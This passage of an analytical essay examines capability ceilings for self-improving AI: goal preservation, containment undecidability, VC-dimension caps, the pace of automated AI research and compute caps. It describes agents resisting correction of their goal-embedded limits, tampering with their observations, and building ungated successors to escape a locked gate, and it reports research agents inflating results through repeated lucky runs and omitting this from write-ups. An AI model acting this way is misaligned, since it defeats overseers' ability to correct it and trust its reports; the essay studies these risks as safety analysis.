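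Suppose each agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. The hedonistic agent sends the command because the new function would give every later moment the maximum score. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to sending the command and not sending it, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't send it, because its current utility function rewards wins, and a version that valued every result equally would win fewer games.

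Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal decision rule, every rule it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Omohundro expects systems to protect their utility functions, with a few exceptions. In a conflict, for example, an agent might gain by changing its utility function to favor retaliation even when retaliating leaves it worse off, since this would deter an opponent who knew about the change.

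Whether a realistic agent has a reason to keep its limit depends largely on whether the limit is part of its goal. If its only goal is to win at chess and the ceiling is a separate rule in its code, it has a reason to remove the rule, because a more able version would win more games. The same way of judging changes gives it a reason to keep the limit if its goal includes staying below the ceiling.

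Yet the theorem doesn't quite establish this second case. Its utility functions score only the agent's actions in the world and its observations, so they cannot penalise a rewrite in itself. Everitt and colleagues saw this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that reaches the same decisions with less computation. A capability ceiling would have to forbid some of these rewrites. The agent in the model also makes optimal decisions from the start, which leaves little room to study how its ability might grow. The theorem is about preserving the agent's goal, and a system can become far more capable while its goal stays the same.

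Goal preservation also makes a realistic agent resist correction. If developers write a ceiling into the goal and later find that they set it too high, the agent has a reason to oppose lowering it. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations. The chess agent could alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, and an agent whose goal was to keep a measured score low could likewise interfere with the measurement.

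### Proof before every change

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes the machine's designer, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who concluded that it can replace even its utility function, but only if it first proves that the replacement is useful by its present standards. The requirement for proof would prevent careless changes, but it would not protect a ceiling that was merely a line of code, because the machine would delete that line if it could prove that it would do better without it.

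Proof also becomes difficult when one system has to approve another, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

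An agent cannot prove that everything its successor proves is true if both use the same formal system. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs lead to true conclusions. The agent can prove this about a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can then only approve one whose system is weaker still. If the first agent's system had ten extra assumptions, each stating that whatever the level below proves is true, the agent could start a chain of ten approved successors. The last one would have no extra assumptions left with which to approve another.

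This obstacle limits self-improvement only in systems that require this kind of proof, so it is not an inherent ceiling. A developer can avoid it by testing successors instead, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but testing does not guarantee that a limit will carry over to the next version.

### What undecidability rules out

One way to enforce the ceiling would be a checker that examines each proposed version and rejects any that would ever exceed it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published as a journal article in 2021) that no such checker can work for every program. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining for every program whether it will eventually stop, which Lu gives as an example of a task no ordinary computer can do.

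For any program T and input I, someone can write a new program that first runs T on I and then harms people. The new program causes harm only if T stops, so a checker that could always recognise harmful programs could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same proof works if the new program upgrades itself past the ceiling instead of harming people, so no checker can always recognise programs that will exceed their ceiling.

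Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends this kind of result to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have it and others don't. Fox (2024) disputes this step in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem doesn't in general apply to traits such as being contained or moral, so it may be logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them.

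Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, their result concerns a checker that has to handle every possible program. Some programs are easy to verify as harmless, such as one that prints one word and stops. A developer can restrict the design to a kind that can be checked. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this.

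One way to prove that a system has a desired property is to build it from components that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Another is to use a program that always stops, so that every test finishes. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so in principle a developer could decide whether it has the property by testing every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to test. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

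Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the output. A judging program checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system always meets the judge's standard, whatever answer the network produces. This guarantee fails if the network runs in an open-ended loop, as agents do, because the loop may never produce a finished output to judge. A counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. The filter doesn't help if the judge's standard is wrong, and writing down a standard for "too capable" may be harder than building the filter.

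Alfonseca and colleagues think that problems such as epidemics and climate change, which people would want a superintelligence to work on, need general-purpose programs that take the state of the world as input. They therefore reject restricted designs. This objection is about usefulness, and it is weaker here because people who accept a capability ceiling have already agreed to give up some usefulness.

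Self-modification adds a difficulty because a restriction that makes one version of a system checkable has to survive into the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a rule that turns each version of a system into its successor. He proves that if the rule turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every version whether the next step will preserve its safety status. In reply to Melo and colleagues, he argues that checking one finite machine does not guarantee anything about its successor.

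Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe. This is too strong for a design in which every version has to pass its output through the same filter and none can alter the filter. The filter's guarantee then carries over to each new version, however much the network changes. He accepts that containment can work if developers give something up, such as the freedom to make arbitrary changes. Checking also causes delay, because the system has to pause after each change to keep the new version from acting before the checker has finished with it.

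He also notes that Rice's theorem covers only what a program does. Structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, are decidable. A limit on a system's form may therefore be checkable even when a limit on its behaviour is not.

### A cap on what the system can learn to represent

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a cap of roughly this kind. Their concern is overfitting, which happens when a learner picks up accidents in its examples that don't hold for new cases. A coding agent that keeps editing itself until it passes a visible set of tests can overfit too, because it chooses every edit on limited evidence. Wang and colleagues divide the changes a system can make into five types, which they call axes:

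- Algorithmic changes affect how the system learns, such as its update rule or training schedule.
- Representational changes affect which predictors it can express, for example by adding new features or a searchable memory.
- Architectural changes affect how its parts are connected and how information moves between them.
- Substrate changes affect the kind of machine it runs on and how that machine's memory works.
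- Metacognitive changes affect the rule by which it selects and approves other changes.

A predictor is any fixed rule for turning inputs into answers. Wang and colleagues ask how each type of change affects the *reachable family*, which contains every predictor that could become available to the system through changes its own rules would allow. Representational changes can enlarge this family directly. Architectural changes matter through the predictors they make possible. Purely algorithmic changes alter how the system searches a family without enlarging it, and metacognitive changes mostly filter which edits go ahead. Changing the substrate usually doesn't affect what is learnable, but moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

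They measure the size of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. Their example is a system that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial of degree d, which gives a VC dimension of d + 1. A polynomial of degree 9 can therefore fit any labelling of ten different numbers, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the predictor will get the eleventh right.

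Switching to a different training method leaves this system's VC dimension at 10, but raising the degree from 9 to 10 increases it to 11. If the system may raise the degree whenever that improves its immediate score, its VC dimension can grow without limit. Setting a maximum degree based on the amount of data prevents this.

Theorem 1 turns the example into a general rule. A family is learnable, in the sense Wang and colleagues use, if some number of examples is enough to get close to its best predictor with high probability, whatever the source of the data. They prove that the reachable family is learnable if and only if there is a finite number K such that

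VC(reachable family) ≤ K

A number of examples roughly proportional to (K + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to get within an error ε of the best predictor with probability 1 − δ. If no finite K exists, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data.

The cap has to apply to the whole family of versions the system can reach, not just to each version separately. A version that contains a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of zero, because one predictor can give each example only one label. But if the system can switch to a version with any other predictor, the family as a whole can have an infinite VC dimension. For the same reason, a system that makes several types of change at once needs one cap on everything those changes can produce together.

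To prove that growth continues without limit, Wang and colleagues assume that the system can always find an edit that raises its capacity without worsening its fit, and that its utility function directly rewards extra capacity. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every uncapped system will grow without limit. One whose utility function rewards only a better fit might stop earlier.

### The Two-Gate rule

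Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a procedure for accepting changes. The system trains on m examples and keeps a separate validation set for checking. Write R̂(old) and R̂(new) for the error rates of the present and proposed predictors on the validation set. An edit has to pass two gates:

Validation: R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ)

Capacity: the new version's predictors all belong to a family G, fixed in advance, with VC(G) ≤ K(m)

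Here τ is the smallest true improvement that the developer wants to accept, and K(m) is the cap for m training examples. The allowance ε covers the error in measuring on a limited sample. With n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is proportional to

√((K(m) + log(1/δ)) / n)

The allowance appears twice because both measurements can be wrong. Suppose ε is 0.03, τ is 0.02, and the current predictor has a measured error of 0.30. The new predictor then needs a measured error of 0.22 or less. The old predictor's true error is at least 0.27 and the new one's is at most 0.25, so the true improvement is at least 0.02. The developer can reuse the validation set for many edits, provided they fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at it.

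Each accepted edit removes at least τ of the true error, which limits how many edits the system can accept:

number of accepted edits ≤ (R₀ − R*) / τ

R₀ is the true error at the start, and R* is the lowest error that any predictor in the capped family can achieve. If the error can fall from 0.30 to 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the system can accept at most ten edits. This limits the number of edits but not the size of each one, since a single edit could lower the error from 0.30 to 0.10.

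The Two-Gate rule shows that a system can keep modifying itself within a fixed bound, which some of the broader arguments against built-in limits suggest is impossible. However, the bound is on VC dimension, which measures neither usefulness nor danger, so capping it would not by itself keep a system harmless. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, even if that predictor identifies every winning chess position. The family of all sine waves, used as classifiers, has an infinite VC dimension, although a single number describes each member.

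Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than worst-case bounds predict, so a system without the cap could keep improving for a long time even though it had lost the guarantee. A system with the cap could also improve if a better training method found better predictors inside the same family, so the rule would fail the better-methods test as a capability ceiling. The rule also lets the cap, K(m), rise as more data becomes available, which makes sense for its original purpose of keeping learning reliable.

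The guarantees also require the examples to be independent draws from an unchanging source, but an agent's actions often affect what it sees next. They need a trustworthy upper bound on the family's capacity as well, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate one when a system changes its tools, memory and architecture together.

### Who guards the gate

The Two-Gate rule works only if the system cannot weaken it. Wang and colleagues call this condition gate integrity, and they warn that a system which benefits from larger models may also benefit from a looser gate. They don't claim to have solved the problem, but they suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to pass a further gate that preserves the cap.

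The further gate also needs protection, as does the one after that. Gumbau Mezquita describes the same regress for AI systems that supervise each other. A supervisor much weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots. To show how bad these can be, he constructs a series of versions in which version t passes every test from 0 to t and fails test t + 1. If the supervisor adds one test per version, it approves every version, although each one is faulty. He argues that a supervisor strong enough to avoid such blind spots would be as hard to verify as the system itself.

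His proof assumes that the supervisors also modify themselves, but a gate doesn't need to. A short program can check that a proposed model stays within a declared size, and people could inspect that program once and then lock it. Schaul distinguishes the parts of an agent that learning can change from fixed parts, such as code the agent cannot modify. Ordinary learning, however much of it took place, would not change a gate in the fixed part. This is a good reason to prefer crude limits on size to subtle limits on behaviour, which would need a judge nearly as capable as the system.

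Even a locked gate controls only the changes that pass through it. If the system can write and run programs elsewhere, it can build a successor that has no gate, much as Omohundro's chess robot could hand its calculations to a separate program. To prevent this, someone has to control which computers the system can use and what it may run on them, possibly with limits enforced in hardware. The people who control the computers can also unlock the gate, and they may want to when a higher cap would give them a better product.

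## How fast automated AI research would reach or pass a limit

A limit that people enforce from outside has to hold as AI methods improve, and AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. The faster that research goes, the sooner a cap on compute stops limiting capability. Faster research also leaves less time between noticing that a system is close to a limit and finding that it has passed it.

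How much automation shortens the time to reach a limit depends on whether automated research speeds itself up. A better system does more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation have a simple model for this. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

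growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people or agents working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S slows further growth by 29% unless effort rises to compensate.

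If effort stayed constant, each doubling would therefore take 41% longer than the last. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring staff and buying chips. With automated research, the software itself also supplies effort. In the simplest version, R rises in proportion to S, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, that factor is 0.93, so each doubling is about 7% shorter. With β at 0.75 it is 1.11, so each is about 11% longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and a ceiling is ten doublings away, at about 1,000 times the present efficiency:

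| β (λ = 0.6) | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% shorter | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.6 | the same | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.75 | 11% longer | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 5.6 months in the fastest case and 6.7 months in the slowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Over the whole distance, the fastest and slowest cases differ by more than four years. Most of that difference comes in the second half, when the people enforcing the ceiling would be preparing to act.

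In terms of Jafari and colleagues' growth model, the fastest case has a p of 1.1 and the slowest has a p of 0.85. In the fastest case, software efficiency, S, would become infinite after about 7.5 years. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so something outside the formula would have to end the acceleration, and that might happen well above the ceiling.

Doublings get shorter if and only if λ is greater than β, and history gives some evidence about whether it is. If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, S eventually grows λ/β times as fast. For example, if effort doubled every twelve months and software efficiency every ten, the ratio would be 1.2, as in the first row of the table. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that the ratio was probably above 1, though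 with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, full automation would make progress accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. Nobody has good records of past research effort, and a small error matters when the ratio is close to 1. The past may also not be a good guide, because staff and computing power grew together, whereas automation would increase the supply of researchers much faster than the supply of chips.

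### Whether experiments would hold research back

An AI researcher needs compute to test ideas, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, one can largely replace the other, while at zero, more of either is useless without a matching amount of the other.

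In one scenario in Anthropic's essay, people still choose the direction of research, but AI does so much of the rest that, as The Next Web reports, 100-person companies could do the work of 100,000-person organisations. Suppose that labour rises 1,000-fold, experiment compute stays fixed, and the two start out equally important. Research effort rises 266-fold with an elasticity of 2 and 32-fold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, however much labour is added. If λ is 0.6, software progress would at first speed up by about 29 times with an elasticity of 2, 8 times with 1, and 1.5 times with 0.5.

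Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, compute and labour were good substitutes. The second accounted for the growing size of the leading models, assuming that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near that size, and gave an elasticity close to zero. Which version is closer to the truth depends partly on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. If they do, clever researchers can save a lot of compute, but they can't if the important effects appear only at full size.

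Scarce compute could slow the loop without stopping it. With an elasticity of 1, equal weights and fixed compute, effort grows only as the square root of S. In the first row of the table, each doubling would then take 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time. However, better software also reduces the compute a given experiment needs. If the number of experiments that the same compute could run grew in proportion to S, effort would too, and each doubling would again take less time than the last.

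A strong bottleneck would help anyone trying to hold a ceiling, because whoever controlled the chips would control the pace. But the bottleneck might not apply at the levels of automation reached so far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes an elasticity of 1 and finds room for a large acceleration. Recent measurements at Anthropic are also relevant to the dispute, although the most relevant analysis is secret.

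### How much faster research has become at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its AI contributes to the company's research. One is that its contributors added 8 times as much code per day to its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean 8 times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculated from this figure that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under each standard economic model he tried. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

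Staff estimates are higher. Cotra, who also works at METR, cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. Surveys of this kind have a poor record. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

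The company's public statements have sometimes been more definite than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company considered it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

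METR's staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they had access to internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

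The public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

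According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the ECI, found that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more work into reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and includes almost all of that faster period, so the later acceleration came on top of the earlier one. But the earlier speedup also shows that a single new method can look like a feedback loop on a graph.

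Outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who could read this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which weighs against a strong compute bottleneck. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

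At these speeds, AI research would reach a fixed limit much sooner. A limit that was two years away at the old pace would be less than 13 months away at 1.9 times that pace, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 16 months. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would be 17 months away. These estimates assume that the new pace stays constant.

Cotra argues that even a constant pace would require AI to keep becoming more useful. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If software provided 60% of earlier growth and compute provided 40%, doubling the overall pace while compute grew as before would require software progress to be 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important to software progress, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster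 progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she guesses that doubling the pace at present would require labour to speed up about 10 times.

Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra growth in labour. If the doubled pace lasts without faster growth in compute, that would be some evidence that the feedback is strong enough to offset diminishing returns. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the fastest case continuing, and one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell compounding acceleration from a single jump.

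### What agents can do when someone else sets the goal

The speed-up at Anthropic came from people working with AI. Agents can also do some research without people, especially when a program can score the result.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, searches much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but its language model rewrites algorithms instead of an agent's own code. An automatic evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a 23% speedup for a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

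AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so its roughly 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a small but real case of AI speeding up the training of its own successors. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size. Any one of them would only slightly reduce the warning time for whoever maintains a ceiling.

The system A-Evolve-Training ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (Shi, He and colleagues, *A-Evolve-Training*, 2026). It changes the data and code used to train a model, and each trial can take days or weeks, much longer than testing a program that AlphaEvolve has changed. Each round began with eight identical agents, each with its own copy of a training setup that people had built and checked. One ran the setup unchanged to measure random variation, while the other seven tried different kinds of change. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote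 the search plan for the next round, under rules it could read but not edit.

The public leaderboard score rose from 0.80 at the start to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 over the four rounds. This put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries, but the gains were getting smaller.

In the third round, the agents raised the score on their own development test from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by improving on one type of problem they had been weak on, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. In response, the system stopped treating a higher development score as proof of progress and looked for changes that might lower that score while improving the leaderboard result. In the last round, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached its highest point. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to do the research, since nobody had told the system not to rely on its own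 test.

Shi and colleagues have compared the system with a human result in only one run. It still depended on people for its base setup, its rules and the outside score that exposed the problem. The newly trained model also didn't become the researcher for the next round, so the loop improved a model but did not itself get faster. They have since used the system to post-train models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. No comparable human result exists at those sizes, so these runs show only that the loop can run to completion.

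Other measures of execution have also risen quickly. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. These results suggest that if automatic tests can measure progress toward a limit, agents could make much of the remaining progress without waiting for people.

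### Choosing what to study

Research also involves deciding which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. The evidence on these decisions is much less favourable to agents.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI of whether two models could invent a new training method. The test compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

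GPT-5.6 Sol's method seemed at first to recover 35% of SDPO's improvement, but Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for its much slower training and excluding gains that did not count. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, but the model still reported a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky variation, although their transcripts showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. A developer who relied on such write-ups would think research was advancing faster than it was. People would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time agents save.

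Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after some poor results. Having the idea was not enough for either model to fully match the original. Owen and Bye still expect rapid change, because recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

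In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance about what would count as success. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper answering it. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

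The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas. Both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned good ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their language-model budget unspent, even though they had judged their papers not good enough.

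AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good work, developers could use them as verifiers to train better research agents, much as in a self-training loop. The two papers can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

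The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. In a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. A larger uncertainty is how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of it comes from steadily improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

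Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks the part of AI research that is harder to automate matters a great deal. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that runaway self-improvement needs a loop that continues without people, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency to friction. He expects friction to weaken all three. Agents can improve one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with better scores is not always more useful. Using more agents also leads to more repetition. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

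If Lambert is right, whoever enforces a ceiling would still have roughly as much warning as present trends imply. His essay came out in March 2026, several months before METR's assessment, and a doubling of pace is hard to describe as a straight line. Progress could still turn out to follow two straight lines, with the steeper one starting after agents took over much of the coding.

The speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with the failures of agents working alone, because a company can have people choose the questions and agents do most of the work. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes current practice in roughly this way. METR's review of the February risk report had already stated that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. The fact that agents still fail a test on their own is therefore poor evidence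 that plenty of time remains.

As long as people choose the research questions and judge the results, they limit how fast research can go. If that work takes a tenth of the time a project used to need, agents that did everything else instantly would make the project ten times as fast, and further improvements in execution would not help. Agents that could also choose the questions and judge the results would remove this limit, possibly quite suddenly. Whoever maintains the ceiling would then have less time than projections from the human-limited period suggested.

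### The time it takes to notice

Forecasts of when that might happen vary, and recent ones have tended to underestimate the pace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a chance of over 60% that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

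Measurement takes time too. METR published its estimate in November 2026, about thirteen months after the faster period began. Suppose a limit was two years away at the old pace, progress then rose to 1.9 times that pace, and the people responsible for the limit waited a year for convincing evidence. By then the system would have made as much progress as it would have made in 22.8 months at the old pace, and it would reach the limit about 19 days later.

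In practice they would have had earlier hints. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published a document with one of its models that estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. People outside the company see less because it often hasn't released its strongest models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Better tests could reduce the delay, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

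Developers can compensate for faster research by setting the alarm further below the limit. A developer who wants a full year to react when research runs at 1.9 times the old pace has to set the alarm 1.9 years' worth of old progress below the limit. If confirming the alarm takes another six months, the distance grows to almost three years' worth. If research keeps accelerating, the alarm has to be set lower still.

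## Limits on computing power

Limiting AI from outside requires something measurable, usually compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Chips are easier to trace than algorithms, which can be emailed, because each shipment has a maker, a buyer and an address. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that only a handful of companies make the chips, so governments could check and enforce a cap through the existing supply chain. Compute has also been a fairly good guide to capability, since models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A cap on compute limits capability only while that relationship stays roughly the same.

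### Two proposed caps

Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He proposes one cap on the compute used to train a model and another on the rate of computing when it runs, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast. The online appendices to his Keep the Future Human, titled *Compute accounting technical details*, use 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. Nvidia's H100, the chip most often used for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At the 40% rate, about 80,000 H100s would take a year to reach the training cap.

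The counting rules matter as much as the size of the cap, especially for systems that help to make their successors. Aguirre counts every earlier computation that could have changed a model's output. A model's training total therefore includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that supplied its data. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and used another 10²⁶ to write examples, and its successor used 4 × 10²⁶ to train on them. The successor's own run is less than half the cap, but its total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ exceeds it. A self-training loop would therefore reach the cap within a few generations, whereas a rule that counted each run separately would reset the total for each new model.

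The count of computation stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and it excludes trial models that people judged and discarded. Without exemptions like these, the total would include every computation that influenced a dataset. But a developer could have a person change the input just to stop the count, and an auditor would have trouble deciding which changes were significant. On a strict reading, trials that an AI agent discarded would still count, so automated research would use up the allowance faster than human research.

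The running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is generous. A language model needs roughly two operations per active weight for each token (a short piece of text) it writes. A model with 500 billion active weights could therefore write up to 100 million tokens a second under the cap, enough for a million agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Real hardware falls well short of this theoretical rate, but even at a tenth of it, 100,000 agents could work together on AI research.

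Aguirre's example of enforcement starts with the US government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to build in controls. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission, sent remotely, to keep computing. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls would keep the best chips from countries that stayed out. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if, for example, developers could prove that their systems were safe.

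The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research on more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise shorten that time.

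### Enforcing a cap in hardware

A compute governor built into the chips would work roughly like this:

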